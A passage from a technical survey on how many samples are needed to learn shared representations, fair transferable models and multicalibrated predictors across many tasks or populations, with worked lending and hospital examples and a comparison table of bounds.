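Baxter's floor applies to a learner that must produce a good classifier for every training task. A learner that only has to find the representation can need less data per task. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) studies linear representations, which turn p raw features into k weighted sums. Each task's classifier is a half-space over these sums. The paper assumes that a single representation allows a perfect classifier on every task.

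In the simplest case, all countries share a single score, higher is always better, and each country has its own cutoff. Two borrowers per country are then enough to learn how the score should rank people, though not where each country's cutoff should be. If the borrower who repaid has a lower score than the one who defaulted, no cutoff can classify both correctly, which is evidence against that way of calculating the score. The learner picks the score that produces such pairs in the fewest countries. For p = 20 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 24,000 tasks, ignoring constants.

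For k sums and arbitrary half-spaces, the minimum is k + 2 people per task. With only k + 1 people in general position, some half-space fits any labels they might have, so the data can't count against any representation. At k + 2 contradictions become possible, but they may be rare, and the number of tasks needed is of order

m ≈ p·k²·( ln(1/ε)/ε )^(k+2).

With p = 20, k = 2 and ε = 0.05, that is about a billion tasks of four people each, even ignoring constant factors. With about 2,400 people per task, the number falls to about 13 million tasks. It falls further, to the order of p = 20 tasks, if the learner does not have to output a compact representation, but such a learner must go back to its whole training set for every new task, much as AIF-Learn does.

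Very small samples per task are enough to learn the representation, but a new task needs enough people to fit its own classifier. A half-space on two sums has VC dimension 3, so fitting one takes on the order of 3/ε² people. At ε = 0.05 that is about 1,200, compared with about 8,400 for a half-space on all 20 features.

Assumptions about how the features are distributed can lower the minimum further. Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, show that one person per task can be enough to recover the shared sums for a broad family of prediction problems, but the number of tasks then grows exponentially with k. In ordinary linear regression, according to their survey of earlier work, it need only grow like k²·p. The minimum of k + 2 applies to learners that must succeed for every possible distribution. The best trade-off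 between tasks and people is still unknown in many settings. For example, *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) proves bounds for a simplified transformer that do not depend on the number of raw features, but leaves the exact trade-off open.

### A representation that is fair on new tasks

A lender might take a representation from a model that treats men and women equally, fit new weights for a new country, and find that the new model is unfair. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, try to prevent this by making the representation itself fair. They measure fairness with a relaxed form of demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. The relaxed form only requires the two groups to have the same average prediction.

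Suppose men in one country average 2 units higher than women in income and 1 unit higher in years of employment. The summary "income minus twice the years of employment" has the same average for men and women. If every summary in a representation has this property, so does every weighted sum of them. A task's average prediction will therefore be the same for men and women, whatever weights it is later given.

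The method learns the representation and each task's weights together, subject to this condition on every training task. With many tasks the condition can become too strict, because once the group differences in the training tasks point in p independent directions, only a representation that discards everything satisfies it on every task. Oneto and colleagues suggest allowing a small average violation in that case.

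Their theorem has one bound for prediction error and another for fairness. A new task gets n people, fits its weights by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty λ on large weights), and uses the learned representation. For features of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared error on a new task exceeds the average training error by at most

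(4/λ)·√(C/n) + (24/(λn))·√( ln(8mn/δ)/m ) + (14/λ)·√( C·ln(mn)/m ) + √( 2·ln(4/δ)/m ),

where C measures how concentrated the features are in one direction. It is 1 if they all lie along a line and about 1/p if they spread evenly over p directions. The last three terms vanish as the number of tasks grows, but the first depends only on n. As in Baxter's result, no number of tasks makes up for having too few people in each.

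For fairness, let G be the squared distance between the two groups' average representations. The expected G on a new task exceeds its training average by at most

96·ln(8r²/δ)/m + 6·√( S·ln(8r²/δ)/m ),

where r is the smaller of p and m, and S measures how large the group differences in the raw features are. If the groups are already similar, S is small and the bound shrinks almost like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

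The number of people per task, n, does not appear in this bound, but it still matters. G compares averages over samples of n people, and chance differences increase it, so on average it is at least as large as the true squared gap. A small G therefore suggests a small true gap at any n. But when n is small, men and women will differ by chance on many features, and suppressing those differences to meet the training condition will remove useful features.

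The fairness bound also needs many tasks. For 22 features, 139 tasks and δ = 0.05, its first term is about 7.8, which is above G's maximum possible value of 4. Reducing that term to 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1, takes about 108,000 tasks. G, too, is an average over tasks, so even with an expected value of 0.01, a quarter of new tasks could have a gap of 0.2.

### Experiments with schools, students and films

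Oneto and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. School contains exam results for 15,362 students at 139 London secondary schools, and each school is a task. UNIGE covers 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, and the models predict their first-semester grades. Movielens has 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. To measure performance on a new task, the researchers left one task out, learned the representation from the rest, fitted the left-out task's weights on 70% of its data and tested on the other 30%.

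The table gives the results on new tasks for models that do not take gender as an input. Each cell shows the error, then the difference between men and women in how often the model makes each prediction.

| Data set | Separate models | Separate, fair | Shared representation | Shared, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 18.36 / 0.121 | 19.43 / 0.055 | 13.77 / 0.088 | 14.84 / 0.022 |
| UNIGE | 21.45 / 0.105 | 22.82 / 0.045 | 15.60 / 0.075 | 16.97 / 0.015 |
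| Movielens | 33.33 / 0.176 | 35.45 / 0.064 | 18.18 / 0.128 | 20.30 / 0.016 |

Sharing a representation reduced both the error and the gap. Adding the fairness condition removed most of the remaining gap and raised the error slightly. Some fairness was lost in the transfer to new tasks, with the gap on School rising from 0.011 for the training tasks to 0.022 for new ones. Constraining only the predictions on the training tasks transferred less well, with gaps of 0.032, 0.021 and 0.025 on the three data sets, although its error was slightly lower on two of them.

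These figures are strangely regular. On School, the fairness condition raises the error by 1.07 and lowers the gap by 0.066 for both separate and shared models. On UNIGE and Movielens, the changes for separate and shared models also match to the last digit. Most of the errors have standard deviations between half a point and two points over the 30 repetitions, and separate experiments with that much noise should almost never match so closely. The direction of the results is plausible, but I would not rely on their size until someone has reproduced them.

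The average school has about 110 students, so a new task had on average about 77 for fitting its weights, which is not a very small sample.

### Fairness from ten examples

In *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020) ran what they believe was the first experiment on learning a fair model for a new task from a handful of examples. Their method builds on MAML, which doesn't learn a fixed representation but searches for starting network weights from which one small correction, based on K examples, gives a good model for any of the training tasks. Fair-MAML adds a penalty that grows when the protected group receives few favourable predictions, or when few of its members who deserve one get it. The penalty only pushes the protected group's rate up, without comparing it with the other group's.

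In a test on artificial data, the new task had five examples, all from the protected group and all with favourable labels. Fair-MAML still found a reasonable boundary between the classes, while an ordinary network trained on the same earlier tasks mostly did not.

The main test used the same Communities and Crime data as Kearns and colleagues' experiment, but with US states as the tasks. The models predicted whether a community ranked in the more violent half of communities in its state. A community counted as protected if African Americans were its largest or second-largest group. Of the 30 states with at least 20 communities, 25 served for training and five for testing, with K = 10 communities from each test state. Fair-MAML achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the ordinary network. LAFTR, an earlier method for transferring fair representations, produced nothing useful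 from ten communities and needed 50 to do about as well as Fair-MAML.

In another run with one test state, the model trained for demographic parity was 69% accurate, and the protected group's rate of favourable predictions was 87% of the other group's. A second model, trained to give deserving members of both groups equal chances, was 64% accurate and had a ratio of 63%.

Fair-MAML has no bound on how unfair it may be on a new task, and ten examples are too few to establish one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rate estimated from ten people is accurate only to within 43 percentage points at 95% confidence. Any confidence in the result must come from the 25 training states and the assumption that the new state resembles them. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that many applications will not have so many related tasks. The test was also noisy, since a state with 20 communities leaves only ten for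 evaluation. If five of those are protected, changing one prediction moves the protected group's rate by 20 percentage points.

### Fair on each task or fair to each person

Fair representations and average individual fairness provide two guarantees, neither of which implies the other. A fair representation means that men and women get similar predictions on average within each new task, while average individual fairness means that each person's error rate across tasks is close to everyone else's.

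A lender's models could satisfy the group guarantee by approving half of the men and half of the women in every country, yet still have a 100% error rate for people with Ana's features. Conversely, average individual fairness can hold even if the models treat one sex or the other worse on every task. On half of the tasks, for example, they might misjudge each man with probability 20% and no women, and do the reverse on the other half.

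The saving in people does not automatically carry over to average individual fairness either. When each task has its own sample, a new task adds n new people, whose data help to estimate the shared features. Average individual fairness uses the same people for every task, so a new task adds only new labels, which provide almost no information if they are nearly the same as the old ones. A shared representation could still reduce the number of people needed there by replacing H with a simpler class, but it would have to come from another source, such as earlier data on other people.

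### When the tasks have too little in common

Return to the lender in 50 countries, and give it 100 features per applicant and a tolerance of ε = 0.05. If the same three weighted sums are enough everywhere, the bound that Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove for a fixed set of tasks requires, apart from constants,

(100·3/50 + 3) / 0.05² = 3,600

people per country. Separate scorecards would need 101/0.05², or 40,400.

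Suppose instead that in country 1 an applicant repays exactly when feature 1 is above average, in country 2 when feature 2 is, and so on. Each country's problem is as easy as before, but the 50 scorecards have no direction in common, so a linear representation that works for all of them needs 50 sums instead of three. When there are no more tasks than sums, the VC dimension of the whole problem is the same as for unrelated tasks, so the requirement goes back to 40,400 people per country.

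The separate scorecards would make almost no mistakes, but a lender that used three sums anyway would have an average error of at least about 42% if the features are independent and normally distributed. This holds for any choice of three sums, however many people the lender samples.

The countries in this example have something in common, because each depends on a single feature. A lender that knew this could choose among 200 simple rules (100 features, each in two directions), and by the union bound about 1,800 people per country would be enough. So whether tasks are related depends on the kind of structure the learner looks for, as Baxter points out. Without any assumption about structure or similarity, nothing can guarantee a gain from pooling the tasks, as Even and Massoulié note.

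A shared fairness condition can fail in the same way. Suppose men and women in country 1 differ on average only in feature 2, in country 2 they differ only in feature 3, and so on, up to country 50, where they differ only in feature 1. Separate scorecards are then accurate and fair, because the feature that matters in each country has the same average for both sexes there. But a shared representation that has to be fair in all 50 countries must drop all 50 of these features. The other 50 don't help predict repayment, so the shared representation's predictions are no better than chance.

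A lender can guard against poor accuracy by testing the representation before relying on it. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses a few examples to test whether the current representation suits a new task and, if it doesn't, relearns the representation from several tasks. In the example above, 30 borrowers would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 42% from one of 5%. Checking fairness takes many more people, because measuring one group's approval rate to within five points still requires 738 members of that group, however many tasks the lender has already seen.

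## One predictor for many populations

The lender in 50 countries could fit separate weights for each country, but a regulator might instead require one scorecard that works in all of them. The 50 countries are then a fixed list, not a random sample of tasks. A hospital faces the same problem when one risk score has to serve every age band and ethnic group.

Two kinds of guarantee suit this setting. One limits the error rate in the worst-off population, and the other requires predicted probabilities to be right within every group.

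### The error in the worst-off population

In multi-distribution learning there are k distributions D₁, …, D_k, each over people and their labels. Write err(h, D_i) for the error rate of classifier h in population i. The learner looks for a classifier that satisfies

max over i of err(h, D_i) ≤ OPT + ε,

where OPT now stands for the lowest worst-case error of any classifier in H:

OPT = min over h in H of ( max over i of err(h, D_i) ).

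The obvious method samples about d/ε² people from each of the k populations, so that uniform convergence holds in each, and picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case sample error across populations. This takes k·d/ε² people in total, as many as learning a separate classifier for each population. Peng (2024), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, notes that uniform convergence requires this many, up to logarithmic factors. The optimal total, however, is only about (d + k)/ε².

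For a scorecard with 19 features (d = 20), 50 countries and ε = 0.05, the obvious method needs 400,000 people and an optimal method needs 28,000, ignoring constant factors. That is an average of 560 people per country instead of 8,000. The optimal method uses about d/ε² people to find a good scorecard for a mixture of the countries, and about 1/ε² people in each country to measure how that scorecard performs there, so it doesn't have to estimate how every scorecard performs in every country.

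The constants matter. Measuring one fixed scorecard's error rate to within 0.05 in all 50 countries, with 95% confidence, takes 1,521 people per country, or about 76,000 in total, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Any real method that had to certify its result this way would therefore need well over 28,000 people.

### Sampling more where the classifier does badly

Most methods treat the problem as a game, much like the one between the learner and the auditor in AIF-Learn. The difference is that the auditor now puts weights on populations instead of on people. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. In each round,

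1. the learner draws about d/ε² people from the weighted mixture of populations and finds the classifier with the lowest error on them,
2. it draws about 1/ε² people from each population to measure that classifier's error rate there, and
3. the auditor raises the weight of each population by a factor that grows exponentially with that error rate, then rescales the weights.

Each round therefore draws more of its sample from the populations where earlier classifiers kept failing. The output is a randomised classifier that uses each round's classifier equally often.

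Suppose H contains only two scorecards. One errs on 10% of applicants in Kenya and 30% in Peru, and the other does the reverse. If the learner starts with the first, Peru gains weight, so the learner switches to the second. Kenya then gains weight. Over many rounds the learner uses each scorecard about half the time, which gives an error rate of 20% in both countries. OPT is 30%, because each scorecard alone errs on 30% of applicants in one of the countries.

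The general guarantee is that the error in the worst population is at most OPT + 2ε. The best single classifier errs on at most OPT of the people in every population, so it also errs on at most OPT of any mixture of the populations. Each round's classifier has error at most OPT + ε on that round's mixture. A regret bound like the one for AIF-Learn shows that after about ln(k)/ε² rounds, the worst population's error, averaged over the rounds, is at most ε above the average error on the mixtures.

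In the example, however, this method needs over 100 times as many people as the obvious method if it draws fresh samples in every round. It runs for about 1,565 rounds with 28,000 people each, a total of 44 million people.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, removed this waste for finite classes. They replaced each round's large samples with single observations, in the same spirit as the version of AIF-Learn that uses one task per round. The learner's side is cheap, because one person drawn from the current mixture gives an unbiased estimate of every classifier's error on that mixture. The auditor's side takes k people, one from each population, but their data can serve again in later rounds. The total is of order

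( log N + k·log(k/δ) ) / ε²

for a class of N classifiers, and they proved a nearly matching lower bound. Ten years of improvements were not needed to get there: Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao had introduced the problem only in 2017, for the realizable case.

The corresponding result for infinite classes took two more years. According to Peng, the best bounds in 2023 were of order (d + k)/ε⁴ and (d + k)/ε² + k·d/ε. The k·d/ε term in the second bound comes from replacing H with a finite list of classifiers that represents it well in every population, and it adds 20,000 people in the example.

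Peng removed this term by reducing the number of rounds, which grows with the square of the width, the difference between a classifier's highest and lowest error rates across populations. Peng first runs the basic method with the coarse tolerance √ε, which needs only (d + k)/ε² people and brings every error rate below OPT + √ε. Peng also discards classifiers that do badly on any large part of the mixture, and can then treat every error rate below OPT − √ε as equal to that value. This reduces the width to 2√ε, the number of rounds from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, and the total number of people from (d + k)/ε⁴ to (d + k)/ε³.

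Using the improved method for the coarse step lowers the exponent again. The exponents run 4, 3, 8/3, 5/2, 12/5 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it, so Peng's bound carries an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the same time, reached (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors by reusing samples.

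The classifier in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* is randomised, so two applicants with identical files can receive different decisions. A majority vote of the rounds' classifiers would avoid this, but it can have up to twice the error rate of the randomised classifier. It can't exceed that, because the vote gets a person wrong only if at least half of the classifiers do. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, note that deterministic classifiers can need more data in this problem, and that turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one can be computationally hard.

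### How many rounds of sampling?

A lender that can query its own records may not mind collecting data in 1,000 rounds, but each round could take months for a hospital that has to recruit patients. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) showed in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that about √k rounds suffice for the optimal total of (d + k)/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with that total for infinite classes took at least on the order of log(k)/ε² rounds. For 50 populations and ε = 0.05, √k is about 7.

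The trade-off is clearer in the realizable case. With r rounds, the total is of order

( k^(2/r)·d + k ) / ε,

ignoring logarithms, and no method can avoid a factor of about k^(1/r). A single round takes on the order of k·d/ε people, while about log k rounds reach (d + k)/ε.

The lower bound relies on populations that differ in how hard they are to learn, which the learner can discover only by sampling. In an example with 100 populations and d = 1,000, one population takes about 1,000 people to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each. Until the learner has drawn roughly as many people as a population needs, it cannot tell whether that population needs more. People sampled from one population give no information about the others.

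With three rounds, the learner can draw 10 people from every population, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 1,000 from the one that remains, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it can either draw 100 from every population and then 1,000 from the one that remains, for a total of 11,000, or draw 10 from every population and then 1,000 from each of the 11 that remain, for a total of 12,000. With one round, it must draw 1,000 from every population, for a total of 100,000.

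No one knows whether far fewer than √k rounds could suffice without a perfect classifier. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as some power of k in an abstract optimisation problem that covers most existing methods, so a much faster method would need a new idea.

### The cost of checking

When a perfect classifier exists, learning for k populations takes far fewer people, about (d + k)/ε. For a single population, a small amount of label noise changes the number needed only a little. If some classifier in H gives the more likely label for everyone, and each person's actual label differs from it with probability at most 1/4, one population still takes only about d/ε people.

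Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that this advantage largely disappears with k populations, even if the same ideal classifier serves all of them. The total is then at least of order

d/ε + k·min( 1/ε², d/ε ).

The second term counts the people needed to check the classifier on each population. A classifier learned on a mixture of populations does well in at least half of them, but the learner has to find out which ones. As with the realizable and agnostic rates, this takes about 1/ε people per population without noise and about 1/ε² with noise. The only alternative is to learn the ideal classifier for each population from its own data, which takes d/ε people per population, and compare the two classifiers.

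Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no better test exists by constructing k populations where the classifier does badly on one and well on the other k − 1. The learner has no information about which population the classifier does badly on, so it has to test them all.

For d = 20, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 20,400 people, compared with 1,400 without noise and 28,000 with no assumption about the labels. At ε = 0.01 it gives 102,000, about as many as we would need to learn the 50 populations separately. Hanashiro and colleagues let the learner output a different classifier for each population, so the high number isn't due to requiring a single classifier.

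A related lower bound applies when the learner can choose whose labels to request. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou found that learners whose output must belong to H cannot avoid a term of k·ν/ε² in the number of labels, where ν is the worst-case error of the best classifier.

The guarantee also gives little protection to anyone outside the worst-off population. If 30% of defaults in one country are unpredictable, a scorecard that errs on 30% of applicants everywhere is as good by this standard as one that errs on 30% there and 10% elsewhere. *Multi-distribution Learning* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lexicographic standard, which minimises the highest error rate, then the second highest, and so on. By that standard, the second scorecard is better.

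### Calibration in every group

Many institutions use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. A hospital might predict a 30% risk of readmission for every patient, and 30% of them might return. If half of the patients are older people with a 40% risk and half are younger people with a 20% risk, the score is calibrated overall but too low for the older group and too high for the younger one.

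Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a collection G. Let p(x) be the predicted probability for person x, let Y be the outcome (0 or 1), and let g(x) be 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error is

max over g in G of Σ_v | E[ g(X)·1{p(X) = v}·(v − Y) ] |,

where the sum runs over the values v that the predictor uses. In the hospital, the error for older patients is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. As with subgroup fairness, each group counts in proportion to its size.

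The VC dimension in a sample complexity bound can be that of the class of predictors or that of the class of groups. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour studied the role of the predictor class in 2020, asking how many people a sample must include for its multicalibration error to be close to the true error for every predictor in the class simultaneously. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, their bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size if the class is finite and on its graph dimension if it is infinite, and they proved a matching lower bound.

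The graph dimension extends the VC dimension to functions with more than two values. It is the size of the largest set of points that can be assigned reference values so that, for every subset of the set, some predictor in the class matches those values on exactly that subset. For functions with two values, it equals the VC dimension.

An auditor can use such a bound to decide when to trust the sample figures for a predictor from the class. The bound doesn't give the number of people needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor, since the class may not contain one. A learner that can build any predictor has a different problem, in which the richness of the groups matters.

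A learner with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² people, where d is the VC dimension of the class of groups. Okoroafor proved that a learner that can search the groups only through an oracle needs about d/ε³ once d is above roughly 1/ε. For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 16,000 people for the first learner and 160,000 for the second. In the hard cases, a few informative groups are mixed in with exponentially many random ones, and the oracle keeps returning the random ones.

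Checking someone else's predictor takes data from about (d + v)/ε² people, where v is the number of different values it predicts. With 20 values, this is again 16,000 people. But computing the error from those data can be intractable, even for classes of groups where the oracle runs quickly. For some classes, a regulator would need less computation to train a multicalibrated predictor than to measure how far an existing one is from being multicalibrated.

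### Why 1/ε³ people are necessary

Plain calibration takes about 1/ε² people, because a hospital can estimate its overall readmission rate and predict that rate for every patient. With a fixed number of groups, |G|, the sample size still grows as 1/ε². The groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| cells, and the hospital can predict the observed average in each cell, which takes about 2^|G|/ε² people. At ε = 0.05, that is 3,200 people for three groups and about 410,000 for ten.

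*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that about 1/ε³ people are necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as some power of 1/ε, however small the power. At ε = 0.05, this is 8,000 people, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

The upper bound comes from balancing two errors. A predictor with K possible values has a rounding error of about 1/K, and controlling the bias at all K values with n people leaves an error of about √(K/n). These errors are equal when K is about n^(1/3), which makes the total error about n^(−1/3).

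The lower bound uses a population of m equally common types of people, where m is slightly below 1/ε. Their true risks rise in steps from type 1 to type m. A hidden string of bits determines whether each step is above or below its standard height, by an amount of order 1/m. The possible strings form a code with exponentially many members, any two of which differ in a constant fraction of their positions.

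**Multicalibration implies accuracy.** Because the risks rise with type, any predicted value v is too high for all types up to some point and too low for all types beyond it. If "all types up to j" is a group for every j, the errors within the group that ends at that point all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so a small multicalibration error implies a small average prediction error. This would take m groups. The proof instead uses a number of groups that grows only as a power of log m, chosen so that their weighted sums approximate every such cutoff. The approximation worsens the bound by a factor of order log m.

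Staircases from different strings differ on average by at least a constant times 1/m. If a predictor's average error is well below 1/m, only one staircase can be that close to it, so anyone who has the predictor can determine the hidden string.

**Finding the string takes many people.** There are exponentially many strings, so identifying the right one requires information proportional to m. One person's outcome provides at most about 1/m², because the candidate risks differ by only about 1/m. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that about m·m² = m³ people are needed, which is 1/ε³ up to logarithms.

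The groups prevent the predictor from lumping types together. It has to measure about 1/ε separate risks, each to within about ε, and each measurement takes 1/ε² people.

### Randomised scores and weaker requirements

The first methods to reach 1/ε³ gave randomised scores, so two identical patients could receive different risks. Noarov and Roth show why the randomness is hard to remove. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, one that never returns and one that always does. A predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It does the reverse for the second type. One third of the patients with a score of 1/3 return, and two thirds of those with a score of 2/3 do, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if it must give all patients of the same type the same one of these two scores, its calibration error is at least 1/6.

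The problem arises only for common types. When every type is rare, the coin flips for different types average out, so the learner can fix them in advance. When a type is very common, the learner can estimate its risk directly. Types in between are too common for the first method and too rare for the second. Noarov and Roth handle them with confidence intervals that narrow as a type appears more often in the data, and restrict each type's scores to values near its interval. Their deterministic predictor needs about 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² people, so removing the randomness doesn't change the exponent.

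Multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement, can reduce the sample complexity. It requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of how weak this is. If everyone has a risk of 50%, a predictor that gives half of them a score of 0 and the others a score of 1 has the correct average even though every score is wrong.

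Calibrated multiaccuracy adds calibration over the whole population, though not within each group. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, proved that it takes about 1/ε^(5/2) people with randomised scores and 1/ε^(8/3) with deterministic ones, when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε. Randomness reduces the number of people needed here because a score can be rounded at random to one of its two neighbours on a grid, keeping its average the same. This leaves the multiaccuracy error unchanged and, with a suitable grid of K values, reduces the calibration error caused by rounding from 1/K to 1/K².

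### Several statistics at once

A hospital planning its beds needs the mean and variance of patients' length of stay, and perhaps the skewness, which shows whether a few patients stay far longer than the rest. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such lists of statistics, in which each statistic has a clear meaning once the earlier ones are fixed.

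Predicting only the later statistics, such as the variance, can be impossible. Suppose half of all patients always stay one day and half always stay two. The variance within each type is zero, so a predictor calibrated for both types must predict zero for everyone. But the variance across all patients, who share that prediction, is 1/4, so the predictor is not calibrated for the whole population. Predicting the mean as well removes the conflict, because the two types then receive different predictions.

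For s ≥ 2 statistics, about 1/ε^(s+2) people are necessary and sufficient under regularity conditions. The proof replaces the staircase with a grid of about (1/ε)^s types, and each type still takes about 1/ε² people to measure. The table gives the number of people needed at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε.

| Requirement | Order of sample size | People at ε = 0.05 |
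|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration for one mean | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration for mean and mean absolute deviation | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million |

### When fairness needs more people

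Learning one accurate classifier for one population takes about d/ε² people. Protecting the worst-off of k populations adds about k/ε², so if k is no larger than d, the total at most doubles. An auditor would need roughly that many additional people anyway to measure one error rate in each population. The addition is this small only if the learner can sample each population on demand. A lender that must take applicants as they come will still wait a long time for members of a rare group.

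Multicalibration needs a larger sample than calibration because it can require the predictor to distinguish people whom a calibrated predictor could treat alike. The number of groups matters less than how finely they divide the population. In the bound of Noarov and Roth, a million groups add about 14/ε² people, or 5,500 at ε = 0.05, while halving ε multiplies the leading term by eight. These are worst-case figures. A hospital that knows its patients fall into four types, each with its own risk, can estimate the four risks from about 4/ε² people.

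### Why the exponents do not carry over to average individual fairness

The lower bound for multicalibration works because multicalibration alone forces the predictor to be accurate. Average individual fairness does not, since predicting by coin flip satisfies it. The lower bound for worst-group error also does not establish how many samples equal error rates require, because worst-group error is itself a measure of accuracy.

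The upper bounds come closer. Each person can be treated as a population of tasks, so that a person's error rate is the error rate in that population. Choosing one classifier from H for each of m fixed tasks then means choosing from a class of VC dimension m·d. For n people, the bound for multi-distribution learning becomes about (m·d + n)/ε² labels, and the learner can choose where to collect them. With 100,000 people, 10,000 tasks, d = 21 and ε = 0.05, this is 124 million labels, ignoring constant factors, or about an eighth of the full table.

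This would limit the highest individual error rate instead of making the rates equal. Equalizing them requires penalizing error rates that are too low as well as too high, while keeping the overall error near its own benchmark. AIF-Learn enforces this with multipliers that can add up to about 1/α and so magnify sampling errors, whereas the weights on populations always add up to 1.

The translation also covers only the people on the list. Each additional person requires about 1/ε² more labels, so no finite number of labels could protect everyone in an infinite population. Average individual fairness avoids this problem by treating people as a random sample and excluding a share β of the population from the guarantee. There is no equivalent of β when the populations are fixed.
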